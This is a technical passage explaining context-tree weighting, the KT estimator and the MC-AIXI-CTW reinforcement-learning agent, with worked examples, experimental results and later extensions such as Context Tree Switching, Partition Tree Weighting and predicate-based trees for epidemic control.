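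Suppose a tree has three leaves. If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1. If the last two bits were 10, that probability is 0.3, and if they were 00, it is 0.5. For the sequence 1110, we follow the branch for 0 and then the branch for 1, which gives a probability of 0.3. The tree is a variable-order Markov model because it uses one bit of context in some situations and two in others.

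The probabilities at the leaves have to come from data. CTW uses the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. If a leaf's context has occurred a + b times, followed by a 0 on a occasions and a 1 on b occasions, the estimated probability of a 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after a single 1, and is about 0.955 after ten 1s. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no bit can cause an infinite log loss. The estimator is a Bayesian average over all fixed probabilities θ, with a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)).

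Multiplying the estimates for successive bits gives KT(a, b), the probability of a particular sequence with a zeros and b ones. This probability doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so a leaf only needs to store two counts. Over n bits, the estimator's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed probability by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

The prior over tree structures follows from a simple code that lists the nodes of a tree from the root down, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth D. A node at depth D needs no symbol because it cannot branch. The prior weight of a tree M is 2^(−Γ(M)), where Γ(M) is the length of its code, and the weights of all trees up to depth D sum to exactly 1. For example, the three-leaf tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32 when D = 3, but the code 101 and a weight of 1/8 when D = 2.

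The CTW prior is a computable counterpart of the universal prior, with the length of a tree's code in place of the length of the shortest program. It gives large trees less weight. *bacontrees* (2026), a paper about software for Bayesian context trees, shows this explicitly in its version of the prior, which gives each leaf a factor of 1/4, or 1/2 if the leaf is at the maximum depth. Multiplying these factors and rescaling gives the same weights as the code lengths.

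### Averaging over all trees at once

The number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. A tree is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees, so if there are N trees of depth at most d, there are N² + 1 of depth at most d + 1. This gives 2 trees for a maximum depth of 1, 5 for depth 2, 26 for depth 3, 677 for depth 4 and 458,330 for depth 5. For depth 10 there are about 10¹⁸¹, too many for a program to update separately.

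CTW instead stores one full tree of depth D, called the context tree. Every node in it, including those that branch, has a pair of counts for the bits that followed its context. The algorithm calculates a weighted probability P for each node from the bottom up. At depth D, P is the node's own KT probability. At every other node,

P(node) = ½ KT(node) + ½ P(child 0) × P(child 1).

The first half treats the node as a leaf, and the second half splits the context by one more bit. The value at the root is exactly the mixture's probability for the whole sequence:

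P(root) = Σ 2^(−Γ(M)) Pr(sequence | M),

where the sum runs over all trees M of depth at most D.

The proof works upward from the bottom. A node at depth D can only be a leaf, so its P is a sum over one tree with a code of length zero. For a node higher up, the proof assumes that each child's P is already a weighted sum over all subtrees that can start there. Multiplying the two sums produces one term for every pair of subtrees, and each pair forms a different tree. The code for the combined tree is a 1 followed by the codes for the two subtrees, so its weight is half the product of their weights, matching the factor of ½ in front of the product. The remaining tree is the single leaf, which has the code 0 and a weight of ½ and corresponds to the KT term.

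The recursion is fast because it multiplies sums instead of listing pairs of subtrees. For a maximum depth of 6, one multiplication at the root covers all 210 billion pairs. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) also notes that the recursion averages over tree structures in linear time, while listing them would be impossible.

A new bit changes only the nodes for its own context, which form a single path from the root to depth D. The algorithm updates the counts of these D + 1 nodes and recalculates their P from the bottom up. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) applies CTW to text at a depth of 20 bits. The number of trees up to this depth has more than 185,000 digits, yet each bit requires updates at only 21 nodes.

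### A worked example

Suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 follow an initial 0, which serves only as context. There are two possible trees, each with prior weight 1/2. One is a single leaf that ignores the previous bit, and the other has a separate leaf for each value of the previous bit.

| Bit | Previous bit | KT at root | KT at child 0 | KT at child 1 | P(root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
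| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/128 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 21/256 |

The root has counted two 0s and two 1s, which gives KT(2, 2) = 3/128. Both bits that followed a 0 were 1s, and both bits that followed a 1 were 0s, so each child has a KT probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The weighted probability is

½ × 3/128 + ½ × 3/8 × 3/8 = 21/256.

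To predict the next bit, the algorithm assumes it is a 1 and repeats the calculation. The previous bit is a 0, so only the root and child 0 change. The root's KT probability becomes 3/256 and child 0's becomes 5/16, which gives a weighted probability of 33/512. Dividing this by the earlier weighted probability, 21/256, gives 33/42, so the next bit is a 1 with probability about 0.79.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The single leaf contributes 3/256 to the total of 21/256, so its posterior weight is 1/7, and the tree with two leaves has the other 6/7. The single leaf predicts a 1 with probability 1/2. The other tree predicts it with probability 5/6, since a 1 has followed a 0 both times. The weighted average is 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14, which equals 33/42. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* uses the ratio of the leaf's contribution to the total, at every node along a path, as the posterior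 probability that the true tree stops there.

CTW is an exact mixture, so the dominance inequality applies to it. For a tree M with L leaves and any sequence of n bits with n ≥ L, its regret against M, even with the best fixed probabilities at the leaves, is at most

Γ(M) + L × (½ log₂(n/L) + 1) bits.

The first term is the loss from not knowing the tree, and the second is the loss from not knowing the probabilities. For the three-leaf tree with a maximum depth of at least 3, the total is about 26 bits after 10,000 bits of data and 36 after a million. The original compression bound in *The context-tree weighting method* has an extra term for turning probabilities into code, which a predictor doesn't need. The bound holds for individual sequences of every length and achieves Rissanen's 1984 lower bound.

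### Adding actions and percepts

To use CTW in an agent, Veness and colleagues write each action, observation and reward as a block of bits. When the agent acts, the algorithm adds the action's bits to the history without updating any counts. The action can then affect which nodes supply the next forecast, but the algorithm never predicts the action itself. AIXI treats actions the same way. When the observation and reward arrive, the algorithm predicts their bits and updates the counts one bit at a time.

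A small example shows how the mixture treats an untried action. Suppose there are two actions, the percept is a single reward bit, and the context is only the latest action. The agent has taken action 0 ten times and received a reward of 1 each time. The tree that ignores the action and the tree that distinguishes the two actions have predicted equally well, so each still has a weight of 1/2. For action 1, the first tree predicts a reward with probability 0.955, and the second has no data and predicts 0.5, so the mixture predicts 0.73. If the agent then tries action 1 and gets no reward, the weight of the second tree rises to 0.92.

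A single context tree for all percept bits can fail to distinguish different parts of a percept, because the last few bits before an observation bit may look the same as those before a reward bit. Veness and colleagues therefore use a separate tree for each bit of the percept, and call this version factored action-conditional CTW. The tree for the first bit has depth D, and each later tree is one level deeper, so they all cover the same part of the earlier history.

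The result is still an exact mixture. Each model in it combines one suffix tree per percept bit, and its prior weight is the product of the trees' weights. The sum over all models factors into a product of sums, each computed by one context tree. The predicted probability of a percept is the product of the predicted probabilities of its bits. To sample a percept, the algorithm draws its bits one by one, each conditioned on those before it.

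Processing or sampling a percept takes time proportional to the context tree's depth D times the number of bits in the percept, regardless of how long the agent has been running. Memory use can grow as new contexts appear, but the tree only needs nodes for contexts that have occurred.

### What the error bound covers

The guarantee applies to stationary n-Markov environments, where the probability of the next percept depends only on the last n steps and the current action, and this dependence never changes. If D is large enough, one fixed suffix tree per percept bit can describe such an environment exactly.

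The mixture does not contain the fixed-probability trees, because its models keep adjusting their estimates as data arrive. The theorem by Veness and colleagues for general mixtures, from the section on AIXI, requires only that some model in the mixture come close to the true environment, and the trees with the right structure do. Their divergence from the environment grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, because each leaf adds a parameter term like the one in the bound above. The total expected squared error over T steps is therefore at most of order log T, and the average error per step is at most of order (log T)/T, which goes to zero.

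If the percept is a single bit and the three-leaf tree describes the environment, the bound on total expected squared error is about 18 after 10,000 steps and 25 after a million. As with AIXI, the theorem covers only forecasts for the actions the agent takes, so the forecast of 0.73 for the untried action could be badly wrong.

Veness and colleagues also bound the error in predicted returns. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy and the planner looks at most H steps ahead. Over T steps, the sum of the expected squared differences between the policy's predicted and true values is at most the product of 2H³, the square of the largest reward, and a factor that grows like log T. The average difference again goes to zero, but 2H³ rises from 128 for a horizon of 4 to 3,456 for a horizon of 12.

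Veness and colleagues also extend the earlier result on self-optimising policies to any countable class of stationary, ergodic n-Markov environments. They admit that applying it to their agent isn't completely rigorous, because the KT estimators average over a continuous range of probabilities, which makes the agent's class uncountable. They argue that a fine grid of probabilities would behave almost identically. The theorem also requires exact planning over the agent's remaining life, whereas the agent plans by sampling only a few steps ahead.

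### The planner

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the expectimax calculation with a version of Monte Carlo tree search called ρUCT. It builds a search tree of possible futures from the current history, in which choices of action alternate with percepts. (This search tree is separate from the context trees that make the predictions.) Each simulation has five steps:

1. Starting from the current history, choose actions within the search tree by the rule below. After each action, sample a percept from the mixture and update the context trees as if the percept had really occurred.
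2. On reaching a history that the search has not visited before, add it to the search tree.
3. From there, take random actions and sample percepts until the horizon of m steps.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average return of every node along the way.
5. Undo all changes to the context trees.

Within the search tree, the planner picks the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C √(log T(h) / T(ha)),

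where V(ha) is the average return so far after taking a in history h, T counts visits, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for the horizon m.

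Every CTW update is reversible, so undoing the changes takes about as long as making them did. The algorithm goes through the sampled bits in reverse order. For each one, it lowers the count by one at the D + 1 affected nodes, divides out the last KT factor, and recalculates P.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* and *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* freeze the counts before scoring new data. A planner, however, has to keep updating the counts within each simulation to estimate how valuable new information would be, as in the earlier example with actions A and B.

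The planner favors exploration only if the information gained increases reward within m steps, where m is between 2 and 12 in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore add random actions that become rarer over time. In one domain, the probability of a random action starts at 99.9% and falls to about 37% after 100,000 steps. The agent's exploration thus depends partly on a heuristic that AIXI does not need.

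### Biased rock-paper-scissors

One of the test domains shows why an agent has to plan as well as predict. It is a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent introduced in *Universal Reinforcement Learning* (Farias, Moallemi and colleagues, 2007). The opponent's only weakness is that it plays rock again if it has just won with rock. Otherwise it picks one of the three moves at random. The agent sees the opponent's latest move and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

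The opponent can win with rock only if the agent plays scissors. The agent's best strategy is therefore to play scissors until it loses to rock, play paper once to beat the repeated rock, and then return to scissors. Against random moves, scissors wins, draws and loses equally often, so the average reward from these games is zero. The agent takes three games on average to lose to rock and is then certain to win the next game, so its average reward is 1/4 per game.

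An agent that considers only the next game cannot find this strategy, even with perfect predictions. While the opponent is playing at random, all three moves have an expected reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer scissors. If it picks among them at random, it loses with scissors to rock in one game out of nine. It then wins the next game, so its average reward is 1/10 per game. An agent that looks two games ahead can find the strategy, because scissors has a 1/3 chance of setting up a certain win.

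Farias and colleagues tested a purely predictive player of this kind, based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which improved a little and then stayed well below the optimum. Their agent, Active-LZ, combines Lempel–Ziv prediction with planning. It divides its history into phrases, ending each one as soon as it differs from all earlier ones, and uses the current phrase as the context for its forecasts. They proved that its average reward converges to the optimum in any environment that depends only on the last K steps, even if K is unknown. In their experiment it kept improving but needed a very long time.

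Context trees can easily represent the rule. Actions, observations and rewards take two bits each, so the agent uses four context trees, and a depth of 32 bits covers about five games. The trees for the opponent's move need to go back only to the previous game. The trees for the reward need only the two moves of the current game, because the algorithm predicts the observation before the reward.

### Experiments

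Besides biased rock-paper-scissors, Veness and colleagues tested seven other domains with known solutions. The agent knew none of the rules in advance.

- **1d-maze:** The agent moves left or right in a row of four cells and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the third. All observations are identical.
- **Cheese maze:** A mouse sees only the walls around its current cell, and some cells look alike. Finding the cheese earns 10, a move costs 1 and hitting a wall costs 10.
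- **Tiger:** One door hides gold worth 10 and another hides a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.
- **Extended tiger:** The agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated but must stand up to open a door, and the gold is worth 30.
- **4×4 grid:** The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching one corner and then moves to a random cell. The observations contain no information.
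- **Tic-tac-toe:** The opponent moves at random. A win earns 2, a draw 1, a loss −2 and an illegal move −3.
- **Kuhn poker:** This simplified poker uses three cards. The opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, against which the best possible average is 1/18 per round.

In the tiger domain, for example, opening the door that seems safe after a single report has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two matching reports raise the probability that the door is safe to 97% and the expected reward to about 6.7. The agent therefore has to listen twice, taking a penalty each time, before opening a door is worthwhile.

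In each domain, the agent first learned while taking many random actions. The researchers then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. The table gives the resources it used to reach optimal or nearly optimal performance on an eight-core 2.53 GHz workstation. The last column gives its reward with a simpler planner, which tries each action and then continues at random, without building a search tree.

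| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
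| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent reached the optimum of 0.25 in biased rock-paper-scissors and matched the optimum of 1/18 in Kuhn poker to two decimals. Kuhn poker took five million steps, although the game has only three cards. The simpler planner was clearly worse in only two domains. Veness and colleagues infer that an accurate model mattered more than deep planning in most of these tests.

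The error bound does not cover several of the domains. In the 4×4 grid, for example, the agent's position can depend on every move since the last reward, so no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine it. The good results there show that a limited context can be an adequate approximation, at least in small domains.

Most of the computation goes into the simulations. In biased rock-paper-scissors, running 5,000 four-step simulations for each decision requires sampling 80,000 percept bits, which takes about 2.8 million node updates and as many reversals.

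The researchers compared the agent with their own implementations of Active-LZ and U-Tree. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in 1996, also sorts histories with a suffix tree. It splits a leaf when a statistical test indicates that the split would help predict future reward, then plans with the leaves as states. It has no performance guarantee and may settle on a poor set of states.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat U-Tree and Active-LZ in every domain where the researchers compared them. U-Tree did well in most domains, but its tests for splits were slow, and the researchers chose settings that let it complete 50,000 steps within two days. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. It could not run on tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it goes through all possible percepts at every step, and the game has 19,683 possible observations. CTW avoids going through them all by predicting each percept's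 bits separately.

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) report that an earlier agent with a single context tree played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million steps, while Active-LZ was still below the optimum after 100 million. They attribute part of the difference to their agent's prior, which gives most of the weight to trees whose contexts have enough data. Active-LZ also has to learn a separate estimate of future reward for each context, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW calculates returns by simulation.

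These comparisons give little evidence of how well MC-AIXI-CTW performs under tight limits on computing time, because it has to run a search before every action. Kim and Lee found in 2026 that an agent using CTW to predict returns did better than MC-AIXI-CTW when computing time was restricted.

The largest test was a partially observable version of Pacman with a 17 × 17 maze, four ghosts and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent's 16-bit observation describes the surrounding walls, the directions in which it can see ghosts or food, the smell of nearby food, and whether it has recently eaten a power pill. The agent gains 10 points for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it.

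The optimal score is unknown, so the researchers could only check whether the agent improved. Its score rose with both more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. One step of this game takes 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four steps, and the planner looked only four steps ahead. Both limits may have contributed to these failures.

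### What a bounded tree cannot represent

A suffix tree of depth D gives the same forecast whenever the last D bits are the same. If a sequence has a 1 at every thousandth position and 0s everywhere else, a short program can predict it perfectly by counting to 1,000. For a tree of depth 32, however, the context is 32 zeros for most of each cycle, so the forecast cannot reflect how long ago the last 1 occurred.

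The best fixed forecast in this context assigns probability 1/968 to a 1, because the context occurs 968 times per cycle and a 1 follows once. Its log loss is about 11.4 bits per cycle. More data never reduces this rate, so the total loss is about 11,400 bits after a million bits of the sequence. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on the same sequence stays below the length of the counting program plus a constant. If the 1 marked the moment a door opens, an agent planning with these trees could never time its arrival at the door.

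CTW's regret bound still holds here, but it compares CTW only with trees of the same maximum depth, and they all have this problem.

Greater depth would solve this case, but it does not help with every simple rule. Suppose one stream consists of random bits and a second stream copies it with a delay of 20 places. A short program can copy each bit directly. A suffix tree that predicts the second stream from the first has to branch on the 19 more recent bits before reaching the relevant one, so it needs 2²⁰ (about a million) leaves. It must learn the rule separately at each leaf, which takes several million bits of data.

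Veness and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They expect the agent to perform poorly wherever no tree of bounded depth predicts well, and to need a prohibitive amount of experience wherever a large tree is necessary. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or audio. One remedy they propose is to let the trees branch on other features of the history instead of only on recent bits. The average over trees would still be exact.

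## Widening the class while keeping the average exact

At each node of the context tree, the CTW recursion averages over two options, using one estimator for all the node's data or dividing the data between two children. The proof that this average is exact does not depend on how a node divides the data, so later algorithms divide it by time, by screen region or by an arbitrary property of the history. They still compute an exact Bayesian average over far more models than they could list.

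### Letting the best tree change

CTW's guarantee compares it with a single tree used for the whole sequence. A small tree often predicts better at first because it has few probabilities to learn, and a larger tree overtakes it later. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) therefore averages over sequences of trees, so the tree in use can change at any step.

Context Tree Switching (CTS) makes this change inside each node. In CTW, the node's two options start with a weight of ½ each, and Bayes' rule updates the weights. After the update at step t, CTS also moves a fraction of about 1/t of each option's weight to the other option. This has the same effect as averaging over all sequences of choices between the two options, with less prior weight for sequences that switch often. The transfer takes constant extra work per node, so the running time still grows in proportion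 to the tree's depth.

Suppose a small model and a large one start with equal weights, and after 1,000 steps the small model's total loss is 50 bits lower. From then on, the large model's loss is 0.1 bit lower per step. An ordinary mixture needs another 500 steps to give the two models equal weight. With switching, the large model's weight never falls below about 1/1000. That leaves a deficit of at most about ten bits, which it makes up within about 100 steps.

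Switching is a disadvantage when one tree describes all the data well. It raises the regret bound after n bits by (d + 1) log₂ n bits, where d is the depth of that tree. For the three-leaf tree from the previous section, the bound after 10,000 bits rises from about 26 bits to about 66. The bound compares CTS only with fixed trees, so the evidence that switching helps comes from tests.

Veness and colleagues compared CTS with CTW on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for testing data compression. A compressed file is about as long as the predictor's total log loss in bits, so a smaller file means better prediction. With both methods at a depth of 48 bits, CTS's files were up to 7% smaller than CTW's, and at worst about 1.5% larger.

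### Restarting after an abrupt change

CTS can change trees, but its estimators still count all data equally, however old. If a coin's bias suddenly changes, the old counts distort the forecasts for a long time. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) drops the assumption that the source stays the same. Its algorithm averages over ways of cutting the sequence into segments and starts a fresh copy of a base predictor ρ in each segment.

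Averaging over every possible set of cuts takes time that grows with the square of the sequence length. Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) allows only cuts that come from repeated halving. Four steps can stay together or split into two pairs, and each pair can stay together or split again, which gives five partitions. The numbers of partitions are the same as the numbers of suffix trees in the previous section, and so is the recursion:

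PTW(block) = ½ ρ(block) + ½ PTW(first half) × PTW(second half).

Because the data arrive in order, the algorithm keeps only one number for a finished half. For n symbols, it needs memory of order log n and calls the base predictor about log n times per symbol.

For example, on a sequence of 512 zeros followed by 512 ones, the KT estimator alone has a total loss of about 1,029 bits, slightly worse than random guessing. PTW with KT as its base predictor loses at most 14 bits, because the partition with one cut in the middle takes 3 bits to describe and KT loses about 5.3 bits on each half. A change after step 300 is harder to describe, because halving can place a cut there only by dividing the 1,024 steps into nine segments. In general, each true segment requires at most about log₂ n + 1 permitted segments, so PTW's regret with the KT estimator is of order (log n)² for each true segment.

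On artificial data with random change points, PTW clearly beat the competing methods when there were few changes. With many changes, a method that took about five times as long was slightly better. Veness and colleagues also replaced the KT estimator at each node of CTS with PTW. This matched or improved on plain CTS for every file of the Calgary Corpus, with gains of up to about 6%, mostly on non-text files.

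In *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025) apply the method to data that contain actions as well as observations. Their test problem is a bandit whose arms change over time. They warn that a predictor can delude itself if it treats its own actions like observations.

### Dividing up a game screen

An Atari 2600 game screen has 160 × 210 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits. Predicting the whole screen as one symbol is hopeless because the same screen may never appear twice. Predicting each pixel separately misses objects that move as a unit. The best size for a patch of pixels depends on the game and the part of the screen.

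*Bayesian Learning of Recursively Factored Environments* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2013) averages over ways of dividing the observation instead of fixing one in advance. For screens, the division is a quad-tree. A patch either stays whole or splits into four quarters, each of which can do the same. One level of splitting gives 2 possible divisions, two levels give 17 and three give 83,522. Exact Bayesian inference over these divisions keeps the log loss close to that of the best division. *Fast, Scalable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Domains* (Gendron-Bellemare, 2013), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the computation grows linearly with the size of the observation and runs at least as fast as the Atari console. The tests covered 20 Atari games.

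### Skipping irrelevant context

All the suffix trees so far read the context in a fixed order, starting with the most recent bit. In the earlier example of a stream that copies another with a delay of 20 places, a tree needs about a million leaves to reach the one bit that matters. If it could skip the 19 more recent bits, it would need only two leaves.

*Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) lets a node ignore a run of context variables and split on the one after it. A node can also make its own forecast or split on the next variable, and the algorithm switches between these options as CTS does. Allowing every order of the D context variables would take time of order 2^D per symbol, so the algorithm limits each path through the tree to K skips, which reduces the time to order D^(2K+1). For D = 48, these formulas give about 280 trillion for all orders and about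 110,000 for one skip, compared with 48 for CTS.

With one skip, the compressed file of geophysical data from the Calgary corpus was 13.9% smaller than with CTS, and two compressed files of compiled programs were about 7% smaller. The gains on text were close to zero. Records in binary files often have fixed lengths, so the bytes that help predict the next one are a fixed distance back, with irrelevant bytes in between.

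The researchers also divided the screens of more than 50 Atari games into fixed blocks and predicted each block from 11 context variables: neighbouring blocks at earlier steps and the last action. Some of these variables are irrelevant to a given block, and the model can skip them. In Pong, for example, the player's action doesn't affect how the opponent's paddle moves. Skipping lowered the log loss by 9% on average and by 36% in the best case. It increased the loss in only one game, by an insignificant 2%. The model processed about 34 steps per second, roughly twice the speed of the game. Allowing a second skip improved predictions further in 18 games but made them somewhat worse in games that did not need it, because a larger class leaves less prior weight for each simple tree.

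These experiments measured compression or prediction, and the Atari actions in the skipping test were random. Lower log loss should help a planner, but the experiments do not show how much more reward an agent would earn.

### Trees that test arbitrary properties of the history

In all these methods, a context variable is a piece of the recent history, such as a bit or a block of the screen. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces it with a predicate, a function that takes the entire history as input and returns true or false. A predicate can depend on a count, an average or the first step of the agent's life. The predicates are written in higher-order logic, a formal language in which functions can take other functions as inputs, so a few basic functions combine into many predicates.

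A list of n predicates defines a state abstraction, which is a function φ that maps each history h to an abstract state:

φ(h) = (p₁(h), …, pₙ(h)).

The aim is to find an abstraction in which the current state and action are enough to predict the reward, even though the original environment depends on a long history. In biased rock-paper-scissors, two predicates are enough for this, namely whether the opponent just played rock and whether the agent just lost. They define four states, and the opponent is certain to play rock only in the state where both are true.

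The new algorithm, Φ-BCTW, uses a context tree that tests p₁ at the root, p₂ at the next level, and so on. Each leaf again has a KT estimator. Plain CTW is the special case in which pᵢ checks whether the i-th most recent bit is a 1. The recursion and its proof stay the same, because they require only that every history follow a single path through the tree.

As with suffix trees, each extra predicate adds a level, which squares the number of possible trees and adds one. With D predicates, the number grows like 1.5^(2^D), so for 34 predicates it has about three billion digits. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) round the growth to 2^(2^D) in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*. A new bit still changes only the nodes on its own path, so the algorithm evaluates 34 predicates and updates 35 nodes. The time per bit is linear in D if each predicate takes a fixed time to evaluate, but a complicated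 predicate can be slow.

In the earlier sequence with a 1 at every thousandth position, a two-leaf tree can separate the 1s from the 0s using the single predicate "the position is a multiple of 1,000". Its total loss after a million symbols is at most about 18 bits, compared with about 11,400 bits for a suffix tree of depth 32.

To predict a whole step, the algorithm uses one tree for each bit of the next abstract state and reward, as factored CTW does for percepts, so the result is again an exact mixture. Each tree's context is the previous state, the action and the bits already predicted. The agent never predicts raw observations, which keeps the problem small when observations are large. The convergence theorem for mixtures also applies to the reward forecasts if some combination of trees over the given predicates describes the rewards well.

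The planner is the same Monte Carlo tree search as in MC-AIXI-CTW. Abstract states repeat, unlike complete histories, so the agent can reuse its search results when it returns to a state.

### Choosing the predicates

A designer can generate thousands of predicates automatically, but the trees cannot use them all. A tree that tests p₁₀₀₀ in every situation has to branch on the 999 predicates before it. The agent therefore selects a short list of predicates before it builds the trees.

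The selection criterion comes from Hutter's earlier work on state abstraction, which adds up the code lengths of the states, of the rewards given the states and actions, and of the abstraction itself. Yang-Zhao and colleagues leave out the code length of the states, because a state sequence can be easy to predict and still carry no information about reward.

For each possible reward, the method marks the combinations of state and action in which the odds of receiving it exceed a threshold, rather than minimising the remaining sum directly. Rare rewards, which ordinary selection methods tend to neglect, can have a lower threshold. A binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, then represents the rule that separates marked from unmarked combinations. Reducing the diagram removes every test that never affects the answer, such as the test of x₂ when the rule is "x₁ and x₃".

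The result depends on the order of the tests, so the method repeats the reduction on many small random groups of predicates and keeps the predicates that survive often enough. In two of the main experiments, it drew 500 groups of 8 from 1,489 predicates. Each predicate therefore appeared fewer than three times on average, and with uniform sampling about 100 would never have appeared, so the final list depends partly on chance.

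Before the epidemic problem, the researchers tried the agent on four small domains. In one of them, Jackpot, the agent can bet at each step and usually wins only if the step number is a multiple of a number on a hidden list. Every observation is identical, so the agent has to count steps. In all four domains, the agent matched or beat U-Tree and PARSS-DT, another method that builds a tree of states by splitting. Both competitors could choose from the same initial predicates, but neither did well in Jackpot or a small taxi-driving task.

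### Controlling an epidemic

The main test takes place on a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 contacts, based on real email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. A susceptible person with k infectious contacts becomes exposed with probability

(1 − (1 − β)^k) / ω,

where β is the transmission rate and ω is the person's immunity level. If β is 0.1, for example, three infectious contacts give a probability of about 27% when ω = 1 and 2.7% when ω = 10.

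At each step, the agent sees a positive test, a negative test or no test for each person, but not who is infected. The tests can be wrong, and infectious people are more likely to be tested. There are about 10⁵⁴⁰ possible observations.

The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population, or quarantine the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. People are ranked by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Quarantine cuts all of a person's contacts for one step and lowers the reward by 1 per person. Vaccination lowers it by 0.5 per person and raises immunity by one level, up to a maximum of two, until the episode ends. Each positive test lowers the reward by λ, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person, or 2,266 in total. An episode stops after 1,000 steps if the epidemic has not ended.

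The 1,489 predicates covered the agent's past actions, the observed infection rate and its rate of change in various groups, and recent rewards. A typical predicate calculates the infection rate among the most central fifth of the population, sorts it into one of 32 ranges and checks one bit of the range's number. The decision diagrams kept between 23 and 34 predicates. For comparison, the researchers also selected 30 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

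| Cost of a positive test (λ) | Immunity after one and two vaccinations | Selection method | Predicates kept | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 4 | Decision diagrams | 34 | Quarantines almost always and ends the epidemic quickly |
| 10 | 10, 20 | Decision diagrams | 23 | Vaccinates almost always, sometimes quarantines, and ends the epidemic more slowly |
| 1 | 2, 4 | Decision diagrams | 29 | Shows no clear pattern but does better than random |
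| 1 | 10, 20 | Decision diagrams | 34 | Does nothing most of the time |
| 10 | 2, 4 | Random forest | 30 | Does not improve |
| 10 | 10, 20 | Random forest | 30 | Does not improve |

The behaviour changes sensibly with the penalties. Quarantining everyone for one step carries about the same penalty as 113 positive tests when λ is 10, and about the same as 1,133 when λ is 1. U-Tree and PARSS-DT, tested with λ = 1, did not improve in either vaccination setting.

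The last two rows of the table are the most informative, because the agent had the same exact mixture and planner but failed with different predicates. One likely cause, according to Yang-Zhao and colleagues, is that the decision diagrams kept predicates about how fast infections were rising or falling, while the random forest kept predicates about recent rewards. In this problem, choosing good predicates mattered at least as much as exact averaging. The study did not compare the agent with the original MC-AIXI-CTW or a neural network.

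The researchers consider the agent's behaviour clearly suboptimal, except perhaps in the first setting. In the second setting, it kept paying to vaccinate people who already had the highest immunity. None of the 1,489 predicates contained enough information to detect this.

### The designer's choice as the prior

Solomonoff's prior gives a complicated test less weight than a simple one because it takes a longer program. The prior over predicate trees penalizes a tree only for its nodes, so once the designer has made each test a predicate, simulating the whole epidemic is penalized no more than checking the last bit. The order of the predicates also matters, since a tree can reach an early predicate with fewer branches.

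Most of the prior knowledge is now in the list of predicates. A predicate that the designer never wrote, or that the selection step removed, has no weight, and the regret bound does not cover models that need it. More experience cannot correct this while the list stays fixed. For example, an agent without a predicate for past vaccinations cannot learn when another dose is useless, however many epidemics it observes.

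In a 2023 paper, Yang-Zhao and colleagues describe a method that lets an operator supply new models while the agent runs. They acknowledge that this transfers "a huge burden of learning" to the human expert. They suggest generating predicates partly automatically, but a designer would still have to choose the basic functions the generator builds them from.

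## Weighting experts when no model is right

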